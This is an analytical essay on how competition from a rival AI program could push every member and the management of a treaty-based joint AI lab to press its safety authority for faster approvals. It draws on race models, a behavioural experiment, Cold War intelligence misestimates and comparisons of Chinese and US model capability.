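# When every member of a joint AI lab wants faster safety approvals because a rival is gaining

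## A joint AI lab, its safety authority and the two usual routes of capture

A joint AI lab is a laboratory that several states would found, fund and govern together under a treaty to develop frontier AI, meaning systems at or near the limit of what anyone can currently build. The states in the treaty, its members, would vote in the lab's governing council, while a director and a group of executives, the management, would run it day to day. No such lab exists, but researchers have been publishing designs for one since at least 2023. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues for a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies, and allows years or even decades for building institutions on this scale.

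A joint AI lab would need somebody to check its work. Suppose its founding treaty creates a safety authority inside the lab, and management needs the authority's formal approval before a dangerous step such as a large training run or a model release. The usual worry is that the member states or the management will bend the authority to their own purposes.

The safety authority can fail in another way. Suppose it has ninety days to test a new model before release, and a company in a country outside the treaty announces a stronger one. Within a week, every member government and the lab's director have asked the authority to finish in thirty days. Nobody has threatened anyone or hidden anything. The governments and the director have all read the same announcement and fear what will happen if the other company stays ahead.

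### Who would vote, and on what

The fullest recent design is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very advanced AI. The note defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. Its author calls it work in progress, has no current plan to take it further and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. It is still useful because it gives numbers where most proposals stay general.

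The plan, which the author calls "Intelsat for AGI", has nine founding members. Five are the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence with one another. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, matter to the supply of advanced chips. Other countries, China included, could join later. Votes follow investment: the US would hold 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. A further 10% would go to countries "in good standing", roughly those that refrain from training frontier models of their own, and later investors could buy the remaining 23% in stages. (Companies could buy shares too, but only countries would vote.)

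A simple majority would settle most questions, so the US would decide most questions alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founding members. These decisions include deploying a model, releasing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and choosing the goals and values its developers train into it. The draft treaty text in the note's appendix is looser. It requires only two thirds of the votes for major decisions, with no condition about founding members, and the same vote can amend the treaty. The nine founders hold 67% of the votes, so together they could meet any threshold in that draft.

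The model for these rules is Intelsat, the organisation that the US and its allies set up in 1964 to own a global satellite system. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the US began with 60.1% of the votes, and fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% from other members. For some of these, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra share fell to 8.5% if members did not agree within sixty days. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously. This is decent evidence that allies will accept weighted voting, but much weaker evidence about what they do when a competitor pulls ahead, because the Soviet system, Intersputnik, started only in 1971 and stayed small.

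Forethought's plan for AGI has no separate safety authority. Development would follow a "responsible scaling policy", adopted by a supermajority of members, that ties each increase in a model's capability to tests and safeguards. The more elaborate protections guard the members against one another. Half of the data centres would be in the US, but the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches in them, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, so that the US could not simply take the finished system for itself.

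Under the author's proposal, members would stop training frontier models outside the project, and countries that went ahead on their own would lose access to AI-related trade. The author hopes this would give the project at least a short monopoly, and so time to slow down or pause. But a country willing to bear the loss of trade could still build a rival program that could overtake the joint lab. One drawback the author lists is that an international project could fall behind competitors more easily than a US-only one, because involving many governments adds bureaucracy.

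An older proposal, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), avoids this problem by assuming a single lab with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. Signatory states would forbid all other training runs above a set amount of computing power and would have cloud providers block them. With no lawful rival, the MAGIC lab would lose little by waiting, so it would stop building whenever it could not prove its systems safe and resume only after new evidence or a breakthrough. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that under competition unsafe systems would win out, because safer ones are likely to be less capable. They leave aside whether states would ever agree to the ban, and they note that better algorithms could let a developer build advanced AI while staying under any limit on computing power. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI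 Lab*, instead propose bringing the two main rivals into the same lab. That would work as long as no third program became a serious competitor.

### Permission and advice

A safety authority in the full sense has a veto. The engineers submit their test results and an argument that the next step is safe. The authority examines both, asks for more if necessary, and approves or refuses. The lab can't take the step without approval, so the burden of proof lies with the people who want to go ahead.

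Among published designs, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) comes closest to this, although it describes a project that the US government would run alone. An act of Congress would give a board of civilian technical experts the legal power to refuse a training run at a new scale or the use of a new model inside the project. Engineers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe in a particular setting, before the main training run, after it, before anyone uses the model internally, and before the model gets access to further systems or data. At each checkpoint, they could proceed only if a supermajority of the board approved. Hastings-Woodhouse contrasts this board with the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees US nuclear weapons plants and whose recommendations the Department of Energy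 must respond to but can reject.

Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) are nearer to the advisory end in *Building CERN for AI*, a blueprint for a mainly European lab modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. A board of independent experts would audit how the lab applies its safety rules and recommend whether to scale up a program or release a model, but the members' political representatives would make the final decision. Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy (2025), in *A Joint International AI Lab*, look for precedents in Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, which handle the most dangerous pathogens.

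### How members or management could capture it

A safety body is captured when it serves the interests of those it should check instead of its mandate. In the literature on regulation the captor is usually industry, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) names capture by industry as a risk for any institution that governs AI. In a joint lab, the parties with the most to gain from capture are the lab's own members.

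Members could influence the lab's safety authority through appointments, funding and votes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would restrict AI research and create no lab, but it includes all three powers. An executive council, initially the US and China, would appoint the head of the organisation and adopt its budget, and each council member could veto the decisions of its technical body. Members who wanted a compliant safety authority would seldom need to give it an order. They could replace a retiring sceptic with someone more accommodating, or hold the authority's budget level while the models grew, so that each test covered less. If that failed, they could vote to set a refusal aside. Their motive might be ordinary economic interest. Petropoulos and colleagues expect countries with a strong hold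 on program funding to favour projects that help their own industries, and they cite political interference in the work of the US Environmental Protection Agency and the European Innovation Council.

The management has less formal power over the safety authority but far more contact with it. Most of what the authority knows about a model comes from the engineers who built it, and they choose which experiments to run and how to write them up. Few people can judge a frontier model, and Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a centralised project might draft many of those who now work at AI companies, so an examiner could easily be judging the work of former or future colleagues. Even without pressure from above, Hastings-Woodhouse expects a project's incentives to favour people with less cautious estimates of risk. She also reports that fear of retaliation has often kept US government employees from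 using official channels for dissent.

Designers have answers to both problems. To limit the members' influence, Petropoulos and colleagues would stagger the experts' terms, let one of the two expert boards propose its own successors (subject to the members' consent) and confine the members to high-level strategy, while the director runs daily operations. They take this division from the European Space Agency. It strengthens the professionals inside the lab against the politicians outside it. Chatham House, a British policy institute, says CERN's founding convention has a similar effect because it gives CERN the immunities of an intergovernmental organisation and contributions directly from governments, both of which insulate it from political pressure. Presumably the insulation is best against a single government, since the others go on paying and can object.

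The remedies for capture by the management work in the opposite direction. Petropoulos and colleagues put their deployment board outside the director's authority, have the members appoint it, and protect the published parts of the lab's internal audits from management influence. Hastings-Woodhouse would give her board the same access to data centres, information and staff as on-site contractors, set up a separate team that only estimates risk, and let engineers raise concerns through a representative who keeps their names secret. Each of these gets bad news to someone outside the management who has the power to act on it. In a joint lab, that would ultimately be the members.

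The members protect the safety authority from capture by the management, and the management and the lab's professional staff protect it from capture by the members. Divisions among the members also help, because a state that distrusts its partners has a reason to defend an impartial authority. These protections depend on there always being at least one powerful party that wants the authority's refusals to stand.

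### When nobody is left to object

A joint lab's safety authority can be captured by the members or by the management. The ninety-day test is a third case, in which all the members and the management press for faster approval together because a rival program is advancing. Unlike an ordinary quarrel over budgets or contracts, a rival's progress pushes them all in the same direction. The safeguards against capture rely on some party that disagrees, and here there is none. Staggered terms do not help much if every government that fills a vacancy wants the same thing. The audit reaches the council on time, but the council has already asked to cut the test to thirty days. Every founding member can use a kill switch, but none of them wants to. An engineer who uses the dissent channel gets a fair hearing, but from people who agree with the director.

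This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. A minister may sincerely believe that a less careful developer will do more harm by getting there first than the joint lab will by cutting its tests to thirty days. The director may believe it too, and after a few weeks of briefings the safety authority may as well. Hastings-Woodhouse anticipates this even in a project with a single government. She writes that if tests are inconclusive, the fear of being overtaken by adversaries may lead a project to tolerate some risk of catastrophe, and that concern for competitiveness could shift its tolerance for risk "even if inadvertently". This is her judgement about a project that does not exist, so it is only a plausible argument. But it doesn't depend on a corrupt official or a weak board, and it applies to a joint lab with little change.

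The members may also be right. If the rival is ahead and reckless, another sixty days of testing has a downside, and a treaty that treated every request for speed as an abuse would sometimes make the world less safe. Whether the shorter test is wise depends on how close the rival is and what the missing sixty days would have uncovered, and nobody knows either when the requests arrive. The agreement of nine governments is arguably some evidence that they are right, since governments rarely agree. It would be better evidence if they had reached their views separately, but in the example they all reacted to one company's announcement within a week.

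The usual kinds of capture depend on who controls the safety authority, so a treaty can guard against them by dividing control among parties that want different things. Dividing control doesn't help when every member wants faster approvals, and if the members all agree, they can also amend the treaty or leave it. The question is what they can put in the treaty at the start that will still bind them when none of them wants it to.

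## Why a rival's advance moves every member and the management the same way

When the safety authority asks for more time, each government on the joint lab's council weighs the danger the extra tests would remove against what it stands to lose if a rival program succeeds first. Governments will differ on both. News of a rival's advance raises the possible loss for all of them without making the tests less useful, so each government wants a shorter testing period than it did before the news.

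### What each party stands to lose

*Who's Driving?* (Young, 2025) builds this loss into a model of competing AI developers. At every step, each player's payoff is reduced by an amount proportional to the combined capability of all the others. A player therefore loses security as soon as a rival improves, long before anyone has built AGI, and the rival's progress helps nobody else unless the rival shares what it learns. Young assumes this penalty rather than demonstrating it, but officials talk in similar terms. President Trump has repeatedly declared that the nation that leads on AI "wins" (Associated Press, 2026, *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation*). David Sacks, one of his top AI advisers, argued that nobody could verify a Chinese slowdown and that the US shouldn't "hand the whole ball game to China".

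The members of a joint lab would lose different things to a rival. In Forethought's plan, the US would lose a lead it had largely paid for, while a smaller founder would have no other program to fall back on because it had agreed not to train frontier models of its own. The smaller state may well be more anxious, although it has less say.

The size of these losses is disputed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead big enough to dominate everyone else. According to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), other countries might copy the winner's system, steal it or rediscover it soon afterwards. A council that accepted these arguments would feel less pressure. But a minister who has just read the rival's announcement can't check them, and will probably plan for the worse case.

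The director and executives lose other things: staff who want to work on the strongest model in the world, the next budget, and their standing with the members, who will ask why the lab is behind. They are also more likely to be blamed for falling behind than for testing too little. Everyone sees immediately when the lab loses its lead, but the harm that sixty more days of testing would have prevented may never show up, or may show up years later with several possible causes. This is inference from ordinary career incentives, but it suggests that the management will usually want to hurry at least as much as the governments do.

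### Who bears the added danger

Shorter tests add danger, and the members can't escape it by winning. *The Tragedy of Productivity* points out that a developer who rushes to advanced AI faces the same risk of losing control of it as anyone else. That risk also gives developers a reason to hold back. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, a game-theoretic study of two rival states, describes a state that expects to share in the catastrophe it risks as "partly self-deterred". The study found that this fear stops some cheating on an agreement to hold back, but not cheating by a state trying to reach AGI first. To stop that, the other side needs a way to detect the cheating.

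The risk of a bad release does not fully restrain the members, because each government counts only the harm to its own people. Suppose the members of the joint lab together have a tenth of the world's population. If a bad release would hurt people everywhere equally, about nine tenths of the expected harm would fall on people with no vote in the council, while most of the benefit of arriving first would go to the members. Each member counts only its own share of the remaining tenth. This can happen even when governments are not callous, because each minister answers to one electorate.

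### Why they all move in one direction

If the next data centre goes to Japan, Germany loses out and will find reasons to object. No council member loses out in this way from a faster release, because the rival it is meant to hurt is outside the treaty.

Although the rival's advance moves all the members the same way, they will still differ in how cautious they are. One that wanted ninety days of testing may now accept sixty, while another that would have accepted sixty now wants thirty. A small advance could therefore leave somebody defending the full ninety days. The members will be unanimous only if the advance is big enough to move even the most cautious of them.

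*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that can switch quite suddenly from safety to racing. Their choice depends on how much they fear a catastrophe and on the gap between their capabilities. A frontrunner that fears catastrophe and is very likely to win pauses. When both states fear being overtaken more than they fear catastrophe, they race, even if they both accept that the race will probably end in ruin. A rival's advance narrows the gap, so it can push a joint lab from pausing to racing even if the treaty and everyone's character stay the same.

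### Gan's estimate of the pull

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, is the usual source for the idea that a prize for arriving first weakens safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes a race of this kind, in which each team picks a level of safety and more safety means less speed. The fastest team wins, and its probability of avoiding disaster equals the safety level it picked. Each team gains by cutting safety a little, the others respond by cutting theirs, and safety falls for everyone.

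In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to estimate how strongly competition pushes AI labs to go faster. He models three labs during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers. A lab that goes faster reaches the end of this period sooner but has less time to learn how to make its models safe. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the future of all three. The labs also compete for a commercial prize. A lab that is a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning it, compared with one in three if all three labs are level.

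Gan then asks how much danger one more month of delay must remove before a lab will accept it, and calls that amount the hurdle. For a racing lab, the hurdle is 8.3% a month. If one rule set the same research share for all three labs in their joint interest, it would be 0.25%. (These percentages refer to cumulative hazard, a running total of monthly risk, not to points of probability.) The racing hurdle has three parts. The ordinary preference for having things sooner accounts for 0.25 points. Another 0.5 points come from the danger that each lab's speed creates for the other two, which the lab doesn't take into account. The remaining 7.5 points come from the prize, because a month's head start raises a lab's chance of winning at the others' expense.

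| Case in Gan's model | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | about 6% |

These figures describe a scenario, as Gan says plainly, and some of them went in at the start. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also imposed the 50% research share, and then set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would choose it. The model therefore can't tell us that labs will race. What comes out of it is the distance between racing and the common rule: 69 months instead of 18, and a catastrophe probability of 5.8%. (If the rule also made every lab spend 25%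 of its compute on safety, the probability would be 4.1%.)

The gap between the racing hurdle and the common one shrinks if the danger is smaller. If the probability of catastrophe starts at 25%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, and the racing hurdle is about 7 times the common one instead of 33 times. Below a starting probability of about 12%, the model no longer fits, because labs would not choose a 50% share in any contest, however weak. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10%. Gan answers that his figure assumes a full-speed takeoff and so should be higher than general estimates. That is reasonable, but it means the results are relevant mostly to people who are already fairly worried.

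The common rule is also extreme, since spending 0.06% of compute on capability research is close to stopping. It's hard to imagine nine governments agreeing to that for nearly six years. A rule that allowed at most a year's delay would lower the probability to 47%, which is about 40% of the reduction the unlimited rule achieves.

When one of the three labs slows to the common-rule pace on its own, the other two slow only from 50% to 35%. The catastrophe probability falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the same rule would bring if it bound every lab. This matters for a joint lab because its ninety-day test binds only itself. The result gives some support to members who complain that waiting alone adds little safety, although an 18-point drop in the probability of catastrophe is not negligible.

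Gan doesn't model a joint lab, but two of his results bear on what founding one would change. When all labs publish their findings at once and work from a single shared frontier, they slow to the common-rule pace, because no lab can get ahead of the others. Members of a joint lab are in roughly that position with one another. Cutting the number of racers from three to two also lowers the probability from 75% to 53%. So a merger helps by removing the members' reasons to race one another. The remaining pressure to race comes entirely from the outside rival, and it affects every member.

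Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more hopeful that fear of disaster can slow a race. In their model, two firms choose how fast to advance while safety improves at a fixed rate, and a disaster would hit both if capabilities ran too far ahead. If the risk of disaster is low, the firms race. If it is high enough, racing can't last and they pace themselves. In between, either outcome is possible. Much of the difference from Gan's results may arise because these firms can respond to each other as they go, while Gan's labs choose one research share and keep to it. Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, and a rival program outside the treaty would have no duty to reveal anything.

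### The White House Accord

Gan applies the model to a real agreement. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that asks each company for four layers of control. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes them. A company should monitor what its models can do during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep them from breaking into other systems. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should check it again. An independent board committee should receive both sets of findings and see that the company fixes any problems.

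The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties, and names no common auditor or testing method. Trump described the approach as "self-policing", according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

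Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because it doesn't limit speed and each company still gains as much as before from going faster. The audits could make the companies spend more on safety, which would help somewhat. But in the model, when every lab raises its safety share from 5% to 25%, the labs also raise their research share to 75%, and the catastrophe probability falls only from 75% to 53.6%. Turning the four layers into law would make them binding but still let each company choose its speed. Gan adds that the model can't show how well the audits would work.

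Unlike the accord's auditors, the safety authority of a joint lab could hold the lab back by refusing approval. In Gan's terms, that is a limit on speed. The members have most reason to resent this kind of limit because it applies to their lab but not to the rival.

### People in a simulated race

Models like these assume that players calculate their responses to incentives. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, observed how people actually behaved. They recruited participants online, paired them and told them they represented two companies in a technological race. The analysis covers 338 people and 2,888 decisions.

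In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half, and Unsafe also paid more in that round whatever the other player did. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2, but a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback rose with the winner's share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Someone in the 90% group who played Unsafe half the time and won had a 45% chance of ending up with nothing.

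Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions: that players facing a 90% maximum would play Safe more often than those facing 60%, and that people's general taste for risk, measured by a choice among gambles, would predict Unsafe play. Neither prediction held. From the second round on, the average player chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups, compared with 64% in a 10% group that the researchers added later. Players who picked the riskier gambles were no more likely to play Unsafe.

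In an exploratory analysis, the clearest pattern the researchers found was that players tended to copy their opponent's last move. In the fullest version of the analysis, the coefficient is 0.607 (p = 0.002), so for a player who had just played Safe and was at an average position in the race, an Unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of an Unsafe reply by a factor of about 1.8. This is decent evidence, but less solid than the p-value suggests. In the mixed-effects model that Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered, the same coefficient is 0.282 and just misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057). They also warn that both players' moves depend on everything that happened earlier in their game, so the coefficient doesn't isolate the effect of a single move.

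The evidence on falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. Being ahead made Unsafe play less likely after rounds where both players chose Safe, but the effect was significant in only one of the two full specifications (p = 0.048 when the analysis included the player's first move, p = 0.113 when it didn't). For a player who had just played Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates add up to a small effect in the opposite direction.

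In the experiment, two strangers played for a couple of pounds, and people who saw their rival take a risk often took one too, even when the risk fell on themselves. Ministers and directors are people, which is some reason to expect the same reaction from them. But the experiment had no council, vote or safety authority, so it can't show whether a group of governments would calm one another down or push one another toward more risk. Every participant had a rival, so it also can't show how much competition itself adds to Unsafe play. The danger was private, whereas a bad AI release would hurt everyone. The players also saw exactly what their opponent had done in each round, which governments watching a secretive program do not.

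### When the members are right

The members may still be right to hurry if a delay would let a less careful rival release first.

A little algebra shows when this holds. Let *a* be the risk of catastrophe if the joint lab releases its model now, and *b* the risk if it finishes its tests first. Let *r* be the risk if the rival releases first, and *q* the chance that it does so while the joint lab waits. Releasing now carries the risk *a*. Waiting leads to *r* with probability *q* and to *b* otherwise, so its risk is

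*qr* + (1 − *q*)*b*

Waiting is safer when this comes to less than *a*. Provided that *r* is larger than *b*, that means

*q* < (*a* − *b*) / (*r* − *b*)

Suppose that releasing now carries a 6% risk, that the remaining tests would cut it to 2%, and that a release by the rival carries a 10% risk. Waiting is then safer as long as the chance of being overtaken is below 4/8, or 50%. If the rival is reckless and its release carries a 30% risk, that threshold falls to 4/28, or about 14%. A safety authority that insisted on its full ninety days when a reckless rival was a few weeks from release would make the world more dangerous, and the members would be right to press it to move faster.

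The formula also shows that waiting is safer if the rival's release is less dangerous than the joint lab's own half-tested model (*r* below *a*), however likely the rival is to get there first. The argument for hurrying therefore depends on believing that the rival's release would be more dangerous than the joint lab's hurried one, and members will find that easy to believe about a competitor. The argument is stronger when the remaining tests would reduce the risk only slightly. If they would cut it only from 6% to 5%, and the rival's release carries a 10% risk, the break-even chance of the rival getting there first drops from 50% to 20%.

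The safety authority can estimate *a* and *b* because it can examine the model they concern. It is in a poor position to estimate *q* and *r*, which concern a program in another country that has strong reasons to hide its progress. Most of the information about that program will come from the members' own intelligence services. The answer usually depends on *q* and *r*, so the parties asking for a faster approval also supply most of the evidence for it.

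Members may also supply a wrong estimate of *r* in good faith, because they lose more than safety if the rival wins. Suppose they dislike losing the lead as much as they would dislike ten extra percentage points of catastrophe risk. They will then act as if *r* were 20% when it is really 10%, and will want to release once the chance of being overtaken passes 22%, although on safety alone they should wait until it passes 50%. A minister can honestly confuse the two losses, because "It would be a disaster if they got there first" can refer to either.

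The formula also favours the members' case for hurrying by assuming that the rival gives up once the joint lab releases early. If the rival releases its own model anyway, at the same 10% risk, then releasing now leaves a combined risk of about 15% and waiting leaves about 12%, treating the two risks as independent. Hurrying helps only if arriving first stops the rival or makes it more careful.

The formula also leaves out how the rival reacts to being raced. *US should not view AI devt through lens of 'hegemonic preservation'*, an October 2026 opinion piece in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, says that China responds to restrictions by building up its own capacity, which Washington may then see as a new threat and answer with more restrictions. The newspaper has an obvious interest in saying so, but the mechanism is plausible, and the players who copied their opponent's Unsafe moves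 behaved similarly. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, nonetheless hold that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries.

Gan's model predicts a weaker response from rivals, at least when one lab slows down. The others slow by less than a third. Nobody has a good estimate of how rivals respond when a joint lab speeds up, but even a modest response changes the members' calculation. Suppose the joint lab cuts its tests and the rival cuts its own in return, raising the danger of a release by the rival from 10% to 30%. When the next model is ready, a 30% chance of being overtaken is a good reason to hurry, though the same chance would have been a good reason to wait the first time.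 The members can then point to a rival that really is reckless, partly because of their own earlier haste.

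## How a rival's progress is estimated, and how often the estimate is wrong

The council might tell the safety authority that the rival program is three months from releasing a stronger model. That estimate probably came from a member's intelligence service or from the lab's own management, which also wants a faster approval.

An intelligence service may have an informant inside the rival company, or intercepted messages. It will be reluctant to show these to examiners without security clearance, or even to other members, because a leak could expose the source. The authority would probably receive a conclusion and a confidence level, with no way to check either. If the other governments have read only a summary of one service's report, their agreement with it is not additional evidence.

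The management can work from more open material. Its engineers can test a rival's released models, read its papers and hire its former staff. But AI companies have used the same kind of evidence to argue against oversight. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces this habit back to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. The article allows that some people who make this argument believe it, but an examiner would have trouble telling which ones do.

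### The German bomb, as feared and as found

The Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs, grew out of fear that Germany would build one first. The fear was reasonable, since the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and Werner Heisenberg, one of the best physicists alive, was working on uranium for the German army. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, later explained that without positive knowledge to the contrary, he had to assume that Germany's best scientists had the full support of their government and industry.

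Groves sent a mission code-named Alsos into Europe behind the Allied armies to find out how close Germany was to an atomic bomb. In late November 1944 its scientific head, the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, read papers that Heisenberg's colleague Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker had left in Strasbourg. Goudsmit concluded that Germany had no bomb and was not close to building one. The German army had decided in 1942 that a bomb would come too late for the war, and the physicists had continued with small reactor experiments. In April 1945 the mission reached their last reactor, in the town of Haigerloch. It had never sustained a chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago had achieved in December 1942.

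Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to the Los Alamos laboratory with the British team, joined the project only because he feared a German bomb. When he learned in late 1944 that there wouldn't be one, he asked to leave, and he left in December. He is usually described as the only scientist who quit the project on moral grounds. Rotblat later recalled that some colleagues stayed out of scientific curiosity, while others hoped the bomb would save lives in the war against Japan or worried about their careers.

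Work on the atomic bomb did not slow down after Germany surrendered in May 1945. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, testified in 1954 that he thought his staff had never worked harder to speed things up than between the surrender and the use of the bomb that August. The plants at Hanford, which made the plutonium, were pushing for more output in the same months. This wasn't only momentum, because the war against Japan gave the project a second purpose. A joint lab would also have other purposes, such as revenue, science and prestige, and these would remain even if its members learned that the rival was failing.

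### Soviet bombs, bombers and missiles

American forecasts of the first Soviet atomic bomb erred in the other direction. In July 1948 the CIA gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. The Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949, and a CIA memorandum dated 20 September still gave the old dates. In 1945 Groves had spoken of about twenty years, while Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw wartime science for the government, had correctly expected three or four. One reason for the CIA's error was that the Soviet Union had learned a great deal from spies inside the Manhattan Project, so its speed depended partly on American work.

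The surprise soon led to a debate over the hydrogen bomb. In October 1949 a committee of scientific advisers to the US Atomic Energy Commission, chaired by Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed a crash program to build one. President Truman went ahead in January 1950, after advisers told him that the Soviets could build one too.

The alarms of the following decade were false. At an air show near Moscow in July 1955, the Soviets apparently flew the same few heavy bombers past the foreign guests more than once. American analysts projected that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of heavy bombers by about 1960, and some projected as many as 800, but the actual number was below 200. In 1956 Congress added roughly $900 million to the Air Force budget, largely for bombers. The next alarm was over a missile gap. In 1958 US analysts thought the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by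 1961 or 1962. In September 1961, after the first American spy satellites had returned pictures, they estimated 10 to 25. Historians now count about four missiles at operational sites. The highest figures usually came from the Air Force, which would receive the new bombers and missiles.

Better information sometimes helped. From 1956 President Eisenhower had photographs from U-2 spy planes, which he used to resist the larger spending demands, although he could not explain his reasons in public. But in February 1961 Robert McNamara, the new defense secretary, told reporters that there was no missile gap, and the next month President Kennedy asked Congress for money to speed up the missile programs anyway. By the late 1960s the US had a thousand Minuteman missiles.

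These cases are famous because the errors were large, so we can't use them to judge how often such estimates are wrong. They do suggest that underestimates and overestimates have different consequences. After the Soviet test, an alarm that proved correct sped up American weapons work within months. The false alarms of the 1950s also sped it up, and the corrections did little to slow it. Officials are more likely to be blamed for ignoring a true warning than for ignoring good news. Eisenhower is the main exception, but he saw the evidence himself and had the authority to act on it. A safety authority that received only conclusions would be in a weaker position.

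### How far Chinese models trail American ones

Progress in AI is easier to estimate than progress on a secret bomb in one respect, since outsiders can test a released model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines models' results on many tests into a single index. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models' hacking skills ("open weight" means that anyone can download the model). The institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested a single Chinese model in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Stanford University's annual AI Index compares the scores of the best models from each country, according to Business Today (2026).

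| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and US models, general ability, since 2023 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models, general ability, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro against the best closed models, hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months (6 to 10 for models of early and mid 2025) |
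| CAISI | GLM-5.2 against earlier US models | 6 months overall, 4 on hacking |
| Stanford, in Business Today | Best US and Chinese models' scores, March 2026 | 2.7% |

The Stanford report concludes that the gap has "effectively closed", while the other rows show a gap of several months. The same gap can be expressed as a percentage or in months. Epoch's open-weight gap is four months, or 8 points on a scale where GPT-5, OpenAI's model of August 2025, scores 150. A minister who wants to alarm the council can describe that gap as about 5%, which sounds smaller than four months.

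Estimates in months have weaknesses too. AISI measured only hacking and warns that its results don't carry over to other abilities. It also compared open models with closed ones, so its results reflect the gap between China and the US only because both open models it tested were Chinese. It has most confidence in its results on 70 short tasks, where GLM-5.2 trailed by four months. The seven-month figure comes from a smaller set of simulated networks that a model must attack in many steps. Epoch dates a model by its public release. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, American companies often hold their best models back for months while Chinese ones tend to release quickly, so the real lead may be about two months longer. Graham Webster, in Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?*, doubts that one number can describe the lead.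 For users who need a model they can run on their own machines without the developer's permission, the Chinese models may be ahead.

A rival's own announcements are a poor substitute for these tests. Z.ai, the Beijing company that makes GLM-5.2, placed the model's coding ability between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On a programming test that CAISI had kept private so that developers couldn't train on it, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than even the older Opus 4.6. The governments in the ninety-day example reacted to a rival's announcement before any such test could have finished.

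Even an accurate ranking can go out of date quickly. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world on one widely used index in July. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth, behind newer American models. A ninety-day test begun in July would not have finished by then.

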